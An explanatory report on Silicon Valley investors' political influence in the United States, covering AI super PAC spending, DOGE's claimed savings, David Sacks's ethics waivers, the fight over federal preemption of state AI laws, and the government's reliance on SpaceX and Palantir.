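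By late October the two companies had received $38.7 million, according to figures from The Intercept cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Their work supposedly ranged from producing advertisements to consulting. The Campaign Legal Center thinks they passed the work on to established firms that did not want the public to know about it, and argues that the law requires a committee to name such firms. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The complaint is unresolved because the FEC did not have enough members to rule on it.

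Public First's nonprofit arm does not disclose its donors. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to this arm in February 2026, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others shaped AI policy, according to WYSU (2026). Under the gift's conditions, the group could spend it on educating the public about AI policy but not on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the network. Carson has said that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X have also given to the nonprofit, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* noted in May that nobody had disclosed where the first $3.48 million of the network's super PAC spending came from.

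The condition on Anthropic's gift does limit how that gift can be spent, but the gift can still free other money for elections. Suppose a group has $10 million and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If a company then gives it $20 million for education only, the group can spend all of its own $10 million on elections without breaking the condition. No public record shows that Public First did this, but an objection to secret money on one side of the AI debate applies to the other side too.

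Anthropic also has a commercial interest in AI rules, because a large laboratory can afford safety tests and lawyers more easily than a start-up. In October 2025, Sacks accused the company of stirring up fear so that regulation would favour it. Anthropic denies this. Its donations, like those of the investors, show what it wants from the government but not why it wants it.

### The California tax on billionaires

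Proposition 40, on California's ballot in November 2026, proposed a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of the state's billionaires. Thiel, Larsen, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and the venture capitalist John Doerr gave money to defeat it, according to Fortune (2026). Someone worth $200 billion would owe $10 billion, so spending $85 million against the measure would be worthwhile if it made the measure even one percentage point less likely to pass.

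Hase (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley Donors Poured $194M Into California Politics* that by late July Brin had put money into Californian politics, after more than 15 years of giving nothing. Silicon Valley donors had mixed results with the candidates they backed in the June primary.

The dispute fits Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (pressing for change). The tax would apply to billionaires who lived in California at the beginning of 2026, so that nobody could avoid it by moving away later. The California Budget Center expected opponents to challenge that rule in court. With exit unavailable, at least for the time being, the donors turned to advertising and votes.

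They also had allies who were not billionaires. Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's largest teachers' union opposed the measure, while the California Democratic Party, the nurses' association and the state's labour federation supported it, according to Common Dreams. One worry was that rich residents would leave and the state would lose their future income tax. A voter could oppose Proposition 40 for that reason without sympathising with Thiel's politics.

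### Musk's control of X

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 for $44 billion and renamed it X. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that the company's engineers had changed the system to show Musk's posts to more users, after one of them drew less attention than a post by President Biden. Campaign finance law treats a television advertisement for a candidate as political spending, but it does not assign a dollar value to the order in which a platform shows posts.

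The best evidence on how X's feed affects people's opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, an experiment that Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to spend about seven weeks on one of two feeds, chosen at random. One was X's standard feed, in which an algorithm selects and orders posts, including some from accounts the user does not follow. The other showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

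About three-quarters of the participants were already using the algorithmic feed. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one moved in a conservative direction compared with those who didn't switch.

| Outcome among people who began on the chronological feed | Stayed on it | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 20% | 25% |
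| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33% | 41% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8% | 12% |

On an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. That is a small change for an individual, but X reaches many people. The change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. Neither feed changed which party people identified with, and the experiment did not measure votes.

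Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and people who moved from it to the chronological feed kept their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm changes whom people follow. People who started using it began following conservative activists, and those accounts stay in a person's feed after the algorithm is switched off. The researchers acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the study could not measure.

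The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts only slightly, from 14.6% to 17.1% of the feed. Liberal posts made up about a third of the feed with or without it. The algorithm cut posts from news organisations much more sharply, from 27% of the feed to 11%, and showed more posts from both conservative and liberal activists.

The 2023 experiment ended almost a year before Musk endorsed Trump, so it does not prove that he rigged the feed for Trump. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter (2021)*, based on an experiment that the company ran under its previous owners, had already found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. Posts that provoke a reaction may do well under any system that rewards engagement. Musk may have inherited the tilt, but he has been able to remove or increase it ever since. X can change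 the algorithm without telling anyone, so the 2023 results are a poor guide to the feed that voters saw in 2026.

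## What have they gained and lost in Washington?

Technology investors have gained more from President Trump than from Congress. Several of them, or people who had worked for them, took government posts. Trump repealed AI rules they disliked and let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell more of its products abroad. But the investors have not persuaded Congress to override state AI laws, and the Senate rejected their first attempt by 99 votes to 1. Musk's cost-cutting office, DOGE, closed a major agency and pushed many people out of government, but saved only a small fraction of what he had promised.

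### From venture firms to government

Vance is the investors' most senior ally. In 2016 he joined Mithril Capital, an investment firm Thiel co-founded, and he later worked for a fund run by Steve Case, a founder of AOL. In 2020 he helped start his own venture firm in Cincinnati, according to The New York Review of Books. The firm, Narya, raised $93 million from backers including Thiel and Andreessen. Thiel gave $15 million towards Vance's 2022 Senate race, and Sacks gave $1 million. Both later joined Musk in lobbying Trump to choose Vance as his running mate.

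Vance did not need an ethics waiver, because the criminal law on conflicts of interest exempts the president and vice-president. In 2024 he disclosed stakes in Narya's funds and between $250,001 and $500,000 in bitcoin.

He owes these investors a great deal but has taken positions many of them disliked. As a senator he praised Lina Khan, the competition regulator who sued Amazon under President Biden. In March 2025 he told a conference run by Andreessen Horowitz that he was a "proud member of both tribes", meaning the technology optimists and the populists.

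Other officials came from the same few firms.

| Person | Earlier position | Government post |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Partner at Craft Ventures | White House adviser on AI and crypto until March 2026, then co-chair of the president's science council |
| Sriram Krishnan | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz | White House AI adviser until June 2026 |
| Michael Kratsios | Chief of staff at Thiel Capital | White House science director since March 2025 |
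| Scott Kupor | Managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Head of the federal personnel office since July 2025 |
| Jim O'Neill | Head of the Thiel Foundation | Deputy health secretary from June 2025 to February 2026 |
| Ken Howery | Co-founder of Founders Fund | Ambassador to Denmark since 2025 |
| Jacob Helberg | Adviser to Karp at Palantir | Under secretary of state for economic affairs since October 2025 |

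The connection predates the tech right. Fortune (2024) reported that Trump gave Kratsios and Howery posts in his first term, when Thiel was almost his only supporter in Silicon Valley. Krishnan left to start an outside institution for AI policy, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026).

The five men at the bottom of the table needed the Senate's approval, so each had to sign a public agreement listing the investments he would sell or the decisions he would avoid. Sacks and Krishnan did not need it because they were White House advisers.

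Presidents often hire from industries that support them. Three treasury secretaries, under Clinton, George W. Bush and Trump, had worked at the bank Goldman Sachs. Appointments from the technology industry show that its investors have access to government, but any claim that they influenced a particular policy needs separate evidence.

### Sacks and his investments

Sacks was a late supporter of Trump. He called the January 2021 attack on the Capitol an "insurrection" and said that Trump had disqualified himself from national office. He initially supported Ron DeSantis for the 2024 Republican nomination. In June 2024 Trump raised $12 million at a fundraiser Sacks hosted in his San Francisco mansion, much of it from crypto executives, according to *The Venture-Capital Populist* (2026), George Packer's profile in The Atlantic. That December Trump named Sacks White House adviser on AI and crypto.

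He served as a "special government employee", a temporary status that allows up to 130 days of work in a year. He remained a partner at Craft Ventures and a host of the technology podcast *All-In*. The conflict-of-interest law still applied to him, so the White House counsel wrote two waivers, one for crypto and one for AI.

According to the waivers, his remaining holdings in these industries were too small a share of his wealth to affect his judgement. The waivers gave percentages but no dollar values, and a small percentage of a large fortune can still be a lot of money. If an official worth $1 billion had 1% of his wealth in AI start-ups, a policy that raised the value of those holdings by half would make him $5 million richer, more than twelve times the president's annual salary.

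In *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a New York Times investigation, Kang, Mickle and colleagues found that David Sacks had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. They reported that he had given his friends in the industry access to the White House and had sometimes promoted AI policies against national security advice. Nvidia alone stood to make as much as $200 billion in new sales.

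Sacks called the article a "nothing burger", according to *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*, and hired a defamation law firm. He said the job had cost him money, because he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments to take it. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) confirms that he sold his stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. Sacks also pointed out that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. That approval is less reassuring because Trump had fired the head of the office at the start of his term.

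The number 449 probably overstates his interest in AI. It includes firms that advertised themselves as AI companies, as a great many software start-ups did by 2025. Some of the stakes may be worth very little, but the waivers hide the amounts, so it is impossible to check.

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told Michigan Public that these were "sham ethics waivers" that gave Sacks something like an advance pardon. Her objection does not require proof that he made a decision for money. Outsiders can rarely prove why an official made a decision, so conflict-of-interest rules keep officials away from decisions that could enrich them.

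In May 2025, for example, Sacks helped negotiate a deal to sell 500,000 advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. The Atlantic found that he had no financial interest in the deal, but noted that Emirati state funds could later invest in Craft Ventures. His spokesperson replied that future investments would not break ethics rules, and that qualified people would not serve if they had to give up their careers for good. There is no evidence that anyone promised Craft money, but the possibility of later investment exists because Sacks could go straight back to raising money for the firm after leaving government.

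In March 2026 Sacks said he had completed his 130 days and returned full-time to Craft. He had moved from San Francisco to Texas in December 2025, just before the cut-off date for California's proposed billionaire tax. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which can only give advice. Its 15 members include Andreessen, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, but only one academic scientist. Packer said in Fresh Air's *How Silicon Valley's new tech right has profited by aligning with MAGA* (2026) that this amounts to institutional corruption, even if it is legal.

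He kept his influence after the job ended. In September 2026, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still called him a top Trump adviser on AI. He told CBS that fear of the technology was "becoming a panic".

### What did DOGE do?

Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency by executive order on his first day back in office, with Musk leading it. Despite the name, it was not a department, which only Congress can create. The order renamed the U.S. Digital Service, a White House technology team set up under President Obama, and put a temporary organisation inside it. That organisation was due to end on 4 July 2026 (Fortune, 2025).

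The order gave DOGE the right to see agencies' unclassified records, but left the power to dismiss staff and cancel contracts with the heads of the agencies. In February 2025 the White House told a court that Musk had no formal authority to make government decisions. That month he boasted on X of "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". The agency, which ran most American foreign aid, closed within five months.

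**Data.** DOGE staff sought access to the Treasury system that makes most federal payments, and to Social Security records covering nearly every American. In August 2025 the Social Security agency's chief data officer, Charles Borges, complained that they had copied those records to a cloud server without proper oversight. The agency denied that anyone had compromised the data. But in January 2026 the Justice Department admitted in court that DOGE staff had used an outside server the agency had not approved. One of them had also signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to examine state voter rolls. The agency said it had seen no evidence that the group received the data.

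DOGE used AI to choose what to cut. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had written a program to find contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program fed only the opening pages of each contract to a language model. The model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Another DOGE tool was meant to pick out regulations for repeal.

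**Jobs.** Kupor said that about 317,000 people left the federal government in 2025 and 68,000 joined, a net loss of roughly a tenth of the workforce. Most left voluntarily, many by accepting several months' pay to resign, but some had limited choice because they risked dismissal if they stayed.

**Savings.** In October 2024 Musk suggested cutting at least $2 trillion from the federal budget. DOGE's website claims $215 billion in savings. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *DOGE's Wall of Receipts Doesn't Add Up* (2026) explains that $110 billion of the claimed total came from contracts, grants and leases, and the rest from sources such as smaller payrolls and fewer regulations.

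*DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that some of the estimates behind DOGE's claimed $110 billion in savings were wrong or lacked evidence. DOGE never carried out $27.4 billion of the cuts it claimed and gave no identifying details for another $7.2 billion, according to ABC News' *DOGE’s claim of $110B in savings was vastly inflated* (2026). Subtracting both leaves about $75 billion, less than 4% of Musk's $2 trillion goal, and even this relies on DOGE's own estimates. Of the 264 leases DOGE took credit for ending, agencies were already ending 108 when it began, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOGE overstated savings on federal receipts website, auditors find* (2026).

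DOGE also based its savings claims on the most a contract could cost. If an agency signs a contract for up to $100 million but expects to spend $20 million, cancelling it saves $20 million, but DOGE could claim $100 million minus whatever the agency had already committed. Total federal spending rose in the 2025 budget year, mainly because of pensions, health care and interest on the debt, which DOGE could do little about.

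**Courts.** Trial judges often ruled against the administration, but higher courts often let it carry on. In March 2025 Judge Theodore Chuang found that Musk had probably violated the Constitution by exercising the powers of a senior official without the Senate's approval. An appeals court suspended his order ten days later. Another judge barred DOGE from most Social Security records, but in June the Supreme Court let DOGE see them while the case continued. The Supreme Court also lifted orders blocking mass dismissals. These temporary decisions did not settle whether DOGE had acted legally, but many of the dismissed employees had found other jobs by the time a court could do so.

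Musk left at the end of May 2025 and quarrelled publicly with Trump a week later. That November, Kupor said of DOGE, "That doesn't exist," according to Reuters' *DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter* (2025). His personnel office had absorbed many of DOGE's functions, as Fortune (2025) reported, and DOGE's leading staff had moved to other parts of government. The permanent technology team kept working across agencies, according to Washington Technology's *DOGE no longer has ‘centralized leadership’ under White House tech team* (2025).

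### Was DOGE following Yarvin's plan?

DOGE resembled Yarvin's proposal to "retire all government employees" so closely that many critics saw the proposal as its source. Yarvin went further in *The Butterfly Revolution* (2022), imagining Trump as a board chairman who would pick an experienced executive to run the government. The executive would send in a force of loyal outsiders, using temporary appointments to avoid Senate confirmation. Musk's role in early 2025 looked a lot like that executive's.

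| Subject | Yarvin's plan | What the administration did | Older example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Retire everyone | Cut about a tenth of the workforce in a year | Clinton cut more than 400,000 jobs over two terms |
| Leadership | A chief executive with full power | Musk led without formal authority and left within months | Reagan asked business executives to find savings |
| Courts | Ignore them | Mostly appealed, though some judges found that it had disobeyed orders | Nixon withheld money that Congress had approved, and lost in court |
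| Universities and media | Close the leading ones | Cut research grants and sued news organisations | Republicans have long tried to defund public broadcasting |
| Elections | Abolish them | Held the midterms in November 2026, when Republicans lost Senate races in Ohio and Texas | None |

The best evidence of Yarvin's influence comes from Vance. In a 2021 podcast interview, Vance advised Trump to "fire every single midlevel bureaucrat" and replace them with "our people", and mentioned Yarvin in the same interview. An unnamed DOGE adviser told The Washington Post in 2025 that everyone in policymaking roles had read Yarvin. So at least some people in the administration knew his ideas.

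But other people had wanted much the same thing for years. Steve Bannon, then Trump's chief strategist, called for the "deconstruction of the administrative state" in 2017. Trump signed an order in 2020 that would have made it easier to fire tens of thousands of civil servants. Russell Vought, his budget director, helped write Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a second term, which included reviving that order. Conservative lawyers had argued since the 1980s that the president should control the whole executive branch.

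Musk also had his own model in Twitter, where he dismissed or drove out most of the staff after buying the company, partly through an email with the subject line "Fork in the Road". In January 2025 federal workers received an offer to resign under the same subject line.

Musk's experience at Twitter explains his methods at DOGE, and older conservative plans explain most of its aims. Yarvin may have made both seem more respectable to readers in Silicon Valley, but DOGE would probably have looked much the same without his writing. The closest match to his ideas was Musk's role as a chief executive with Trump as chairman, an arrangement that broke down within five months because Trump kept the power to let Musk go.

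### What did they get on AI?

Most of the investors' victories on AI needed only Trump's signature. The table includes demands that Nvidia and the large AI companies made and that Sacks or Andreessen supported.

| Demand | Result | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal Biden's order on AI safety | Won in January 2025 | Trump |
| Make rapid AI growth national policy | Won in July 2025 | Trump |
| Sell advanced chips more widely | Largely won between May and December 2025 | Trump |
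| Stop states from regulating AI for ten years | Lost in July 2025, by 99 to 1 | Senate |
| Challenge state AI laws in court | Won in December 2025 | Trump |
| Replace state laws with one federal law | Not achieved by October 2026 | Congress |

Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump's administration called such rules a burden. The Atlantic reported that at one company, complying had taken one employee one day a year. A White House that wanted less regulation in general might have repealed the order anyway, as the 2024 Republican platform had promised.

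The **AI Action Plan** of July 2025 called for faster construction of data centres and American dominance in AI. Sacks signed it, and *All-In* co-hosted the launch. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had rejected an earlier proposal to make the podcast the only sponsor. The plan's main author, Dean Ball, a technology researcher who spent four months in the White House, told Packer that it did not require the country to choose between innovation and safety. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls.

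Policy on **chip exports** nevertheless moved the other way. In April 2025, Trump banned sales of the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip, to China. In July, a week before the plan appeared, Nvidia announced that it could sell the H20 there again, and in December Trump allowed sales of the much better H200. Sacks argued that America would win if the world built on American technology, giving it 80% to 90% of the market. Oren Cass, who runs the conservative think tank American Compass, called this argument "ridiculously inadequate", because China intends to replace American chips as soon as it can.

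A former White House official told Packer that Sacks got his way by bringing Huang to see the president. Sacks's lawyers said he had formed his views independently, after consulting and reading hundreds of experts. Trump also likes commercial deals and had his own relationship with Huang. Sacks probably helped, but an anonymous account from the policy's opponents is not enough to show that he was decisive.

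The investors' main success in Congress was a crypto law, the GENIUS Act of July 2025. It requires companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a constant value, to hold a dollar or a similarly safe asset for each one. Many Democrats voted for it. The industry wanted clear rules, and Democrats could tell voters that they had imposed some. On AI, the investors first asked Congress to remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

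### The fight over state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a conflicting state law. Andreessen argues that start-ups need preemption because they cannot afford to follow 50 sets of rules. If each state's law cost a company $100,000 a year to follow, twenty such laws would cost $2 million. That would be a trivial expense for Google but a fifth of the budget of a start-up with $10 million. This is a reasonable argument for one national standard, but it doesn't justify having no standard.

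In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate could pass the bill with a simple majority only if its contents concerned the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied the ban to federal broadband funding, so that states that kept enforcing their AI laws would risk losing some of that money.

Politicians from both parties opposed the ban. Forty state attorneys general objected, as did 17 Republican governors. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, said she had not known the ban was in the bill when she voted for it, and would have voted no if she had. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, where a new law protected musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Cruz, then abandoned it and proposed removing the ban altogether.

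Opposition to the ban was weaker than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. A few days earlier, Cruz had seemed close to a majority. Once the compromise collapsed, the ban's supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it, and even Cruz, its sponsor, voted to remove it. That still leaves the ban with very little support to build on.

Sacks and his allies tried again that autumn. When Congress would not put preemption into the annual defence bill, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. As Michigan Public reported, the order instructed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered "onerous". It also threatened some states' broadband money. Packer's profile overstates the order by saying it banned states from regulating AI, since a president cannot cancel a state law by decree. States had passed more than 100 AI laws by then, and judges would have to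 consider the challenges one at a time. New York's governor signed Bores's RAISE Act later that month.

Supporters of preemption then began offering federal rules in exchange. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would stop states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections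 for Three Years* (2026).

By September, Senate negotiators were considering much tougher terms. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would override state laws but also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Just over a year earlier, preemption would have required nothing of the companies in return. For investors who want AI developed quickly, federal control over which models a company may release may be worse than a patchwork of state laws.

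The White House wavered as well. In May 2026 it said it was considering making companies share safety test results, which Biden's order had required. Later that month, technology billionaires persuaded Trump to back off an AI executive order, according to Fortune's *David Sacks* page. In September, after AI company leaders had warned about the technology, several companies signed a voluntary agreement to have their work reviewed. Trump also promised a new AI adviser. Gold (2026) dismissed this in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry's problems* as an attempt to repair the industry's image.

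The job went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that Kupor would sit on Clayton's task force and that Congress had still not passed a law broadly regulating AI.

### The tech right against the populists

The investors joined a party whose voters do not share many of their interests. They quarrelled with Trump's populist supporters over immigration before he took office. Musk defended H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, while Bannon wanted to end them. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for workers abroad, a defeat for many technology employers.

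Their quarrel over AI is more serious. Bannon told Michigan Public that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill involved ten times more regulation than developing one of the most dangerous technologies ever invented. He wants laboratories to pause their pursuit of superintelligence until people understand the risks better. He also fears the industry will ask taxpayers for a bailout if its investments collapse. Sacks has written that there will be "no federal bailout for AI", but in 2023 he called loudly for the government to protect deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, where many start-ups kept their money.

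Populists do not always win these fights. Jim Banks, a Republican senator close to Trump's movement, and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren supported a proposal called GAIN AI, which would have made Nvidia serve American customers before Chinese ones. Sacks failed to persuade Republican senators to drop it from their version of the defence bill. Then the White House opposed it, and House Republican leaders removed it in December 2025. The investors benefited here because stopping a law is easier than passing one, but this was a disadvantage when they needed a law of their own.

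State governments were the populists' most useful allies. Federal preemption takes power from governors and state legislators whatever they think of AI, so Republicans in Utah, Florida and Texas had a reason to side with Democrats in California. Many of the laws at risk were also popular, such as those on sexual deepfakes and chatbots that harm children, and a senator who voted to suspend them would have had to justify that vote to parents.

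Packer concludes that Sacks won his policy fights but may have failed politically, because he made Trump look like the servant of billionaires. Cass thinks the tech right understands American voters poorly. Neither is neutral, since Packer is a severe critic of the administration and Cass opposed Sacks on China. Still, the Senate vote gives their view some support.

The split also makes it harder to describe the tech right and Trump's movement as a single authoritarian project. Bannon opposes the investors on AI, yet he backed Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election and wanted to dismantle the federal bureaucracy long before Musk tried. He objects to who holds power and what they do with it. He has promised to go after politicians who accept help from Innovation Council, a pro-AI lobby that Sacks helped create, and told Packer, "You take that money and you're dead."

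## How dependent is the state on their companies?

The American government would need years to replace SpaceX, but it could replace Palantir or Anduril with some cost and delay. A supplier gains power over a government only when the government needs its service, has nowhere else to get it, and cannot stop the owner from withdrawing or changing it. The firm that laid a city's water pipes does not gain this power, even though the city needs the pipes and would struggle to replace them, because the firm cannot take them back.

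The size of a company's contract is a poor guide to its power over the state. Suppose an army pays $50 million a year for a satellite link, and losing the link would cost it $200 million a month. The link's owner can threaten $200 million of damage if a rival could take over within a month, but $4.8 billion, almost a hundred times the yearly fee, if a replacement would take two years.

| Service | Main contracts | Alternatives | What the owner can do |
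|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX: rocket launches | $5.9 billion for 28 military launches, awarded in 2025 | Two American rivals, both in trouble in 2026 | Refuse bookings or retire a rocket |
| SpaceX: Starlink and its military version, Starshield | Pentagon and allied subscriptions; a $1.8 billion spy-satellite contract from 2021 | Much smaller networks, such as OneWeb and Amazon's | Switch off an area or a single terminal |
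| Palantir: data analysis | Up to $10 billion from the Army over ten years, agreed in 2025 | Other software firms, after a slow move | Stop updates and support |
| Anduril: drones, sensors and the software that links them | Up to $20 billion from the Army over ten years, agreed in 2026 | General Atomics and the older arms makers | Stop updates and support |

The two Army figures are upper limits, and the Army can spend far less. Anduril is the easiest of the three companies to replace. It took over the Army's troubled headset programme from Microsoft in 2025, and it could lose work to another company in the same way.

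### Launching military satellites

In 2020 the Pentagon awarded national security launch contracts to SpaceX and United Launch Alliance (ULA), which is owned by Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Strout (2020), in *SpaceX and ULA win massive national security launch contracts*, reported that the two companies would share more than 30 heavy launches planned for fiscal years 2022 to 2027. ULA got the larger share.

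SpaceX was making 85% of American launches by 2025, according to Politico reporting summarised in *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program* (Boggioni, 2026). That figure exaggerates the Pentagon's dependence because it includes SpaceX's many launches of its own Starlink satellites. In April 2025 the Space Force divided 54 future military launches among three companies, and SpaceX got 28 (52%).

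The other two companies have since struggled. Booster problems grounded ULA's Vulcan rocket in 2026, and in May a New Glenn rocket built by Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, exploded on the company's only Florida launchpad. SpaceX is retiring its Falcon 9 in favour of the much larger Starship, which many military satellites were not built to fit. Boggioni reports that when the Space Force tried to book three missions, SpaceX declined and no other company offered to fly them. A senior Space Force official played down the problem.

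SpaceX had an ordinary commercial reason for this, since it expects Starship to earn more. Nothing suggests that Musk meant to pressure anyone. But the timing of the Pentagon's satellites now depends on a private company's product plans, and Musk has also gained a say in what the Pentagon will buy. *Pentagon Taps Elon Musk To Help Military Decide Which Weapons To Build* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reported that he received an advisory role on future weapons while SpaceX held $8 billion in defence contracts.

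### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink in Ukraine is the clearest case of an owner using his discretion in a war. Musk switched the service on within hours of a Ukrainian minister's request in February 2022, and the army came to rely on it to communicate and fly drones.

That September, Ukrainian sea drones heading to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea, lost their connection. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He also said that American sanctions prevented him from serving Crimea without the government's permission. Isaacson accepted the correction.

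Reuters reported a more serious case in July 2025. Three people familiar with the matter said that in late September 2022 Musk ordered Starlink coverage cut in areas including parts of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. At least a hundred terminals reportedly lost service, and soldiers lost contact with their drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The evidence for the order still comes from unnamed sources, unlike the Crimean refusal, which Musk described himself.

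Refusing to turn a service on is easier to defend than cutting it off during a battle. In both cases, though, a businessman whom no government had appointed would have decided whether an ally's operation could go ahead. In March 2025 Musk wrote of Starlink that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off", then promised that he never would. Poland was paying roughly $50 million a year for much of the service.

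The same control has also helped Ukraine. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian defence ministry limited service to registered terminals, which cut off Russian units using smuggled ones.

Contracts can limit an owner's discretion. The Pentagon began paying for some of Ukraine's Starlink service in 2023, and Musk said at the time that the American government would own and control Starshield. Contracts do less to prevent failures. YAC News' *Militaries' reliance on SpaceX leaves wartime communications in one company's hands* (2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptors have lost their Starshield links twice since October. YAC News is a small outlet, and a lost link does not show that anyone cut it deliberately.

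### Palantir and government data

Palantir's software joins records from separate databases so that an official can search them together. The company has worked with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, since 2014. TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations* reported in April 2025 that ICE would pay Palantir almost $30 million for a new system. According to the contract papers, the system would help ICE choose whom to arrest, track people who leave the country on their own, and manage each deportation from start to finish. ICE skipped a competition for the contract, arguing that only Palantir could deliver in time.

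In October 2026, ICE cancelled a competition worth $5 million to $10 million for a system that tracks visa screening, and moved the work to Palantir's Foundry platform. Tang (2026) found in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* that there was no price, schedule or reason for choosing Palantir in the public notice. Each system that moves to Foundry makes it more convenient to put the next one there, so dependence can grow through small purchases that attract little attention.

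Palantir also built ELITE, an app that shows ICE officers possible targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be correct. According to *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026), the government never published the privacy assessment that the law requires for the app. ICE also let new employees see restricted information before they had passed background checks.

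The range of data keeps widening. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) describes records indicating that ICE wants to add files from a commercial data broker. *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026) cites internal documents indicating that ICE had given Palantir voter data and that the company was preparing to load it into a surveillance tool. The documents describe preparations, which is weaker evidence than a record of agents using the data.

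Other agencies also use Foundry. In March 2025 Trump ordered departments to share unclassified records with one another, and The New York Times reported in May that at least four of them had Palantir's software. Critics feared the government would create a single file on every American. Thirteen former employees published a letter that month accusing Palantir's leaders of abandoning its founding principles and helping to normalise authoritarianism. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that people who gave information to a health programme did not expect ICE to use it to find them.

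Palantir denies building a master database. It says that each customer owns its data, decides what to load and controls who can see it, and that Palantir may not combine one customer's records with another's. If that is right, Palantir itself is not watching the population, but critics can still object that the government can now do so with much less work. If an official needs an hour to collect one person's records from five agencies, checking 10,000 people takes 10,000 hours. If linked records cut that to a minute per person, it takes about 167 hours. The delay used to protect people the government had no particular reason to investigate.

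Some accusations go beyond the evidence. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Domestic Terrorism’*, writes that Palantir researched protest prediction for the US Army and asks whether its tools now target dissent. The question is fair, but that research does not show that ICE uses Palantir's ELITE tool against protesters.

Palantir's work for ICE mainly increases the government's power over individuals. Palantir's own power over the government is smaller and comes from the difficulty of moving years of data and habits to another system.

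### What can "The Authoritarian Stack" prove?

The Authoritarian Stack is a website that maps ties between these companies, their investors and public officials. Francesca Bria, an Italian specialist in technology policy, led the project with the journalist José Bautista. According to FES's *The Authoritarian Stack* (2025), the map draws on public sources and covers 245 actors, "thousands of verified connections" and $45 billion in financial flows. The FES, a foundation close to Germany's Social Democrats, funded the project. Civic Tech Field Guide's *The Authoritarian Stack* adds that the Autonomy Institute analysed the data and that the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, close to Germany's Left party, supported the work. The data is public, so anyone can check it, and the funders' politics do not make it wrong.

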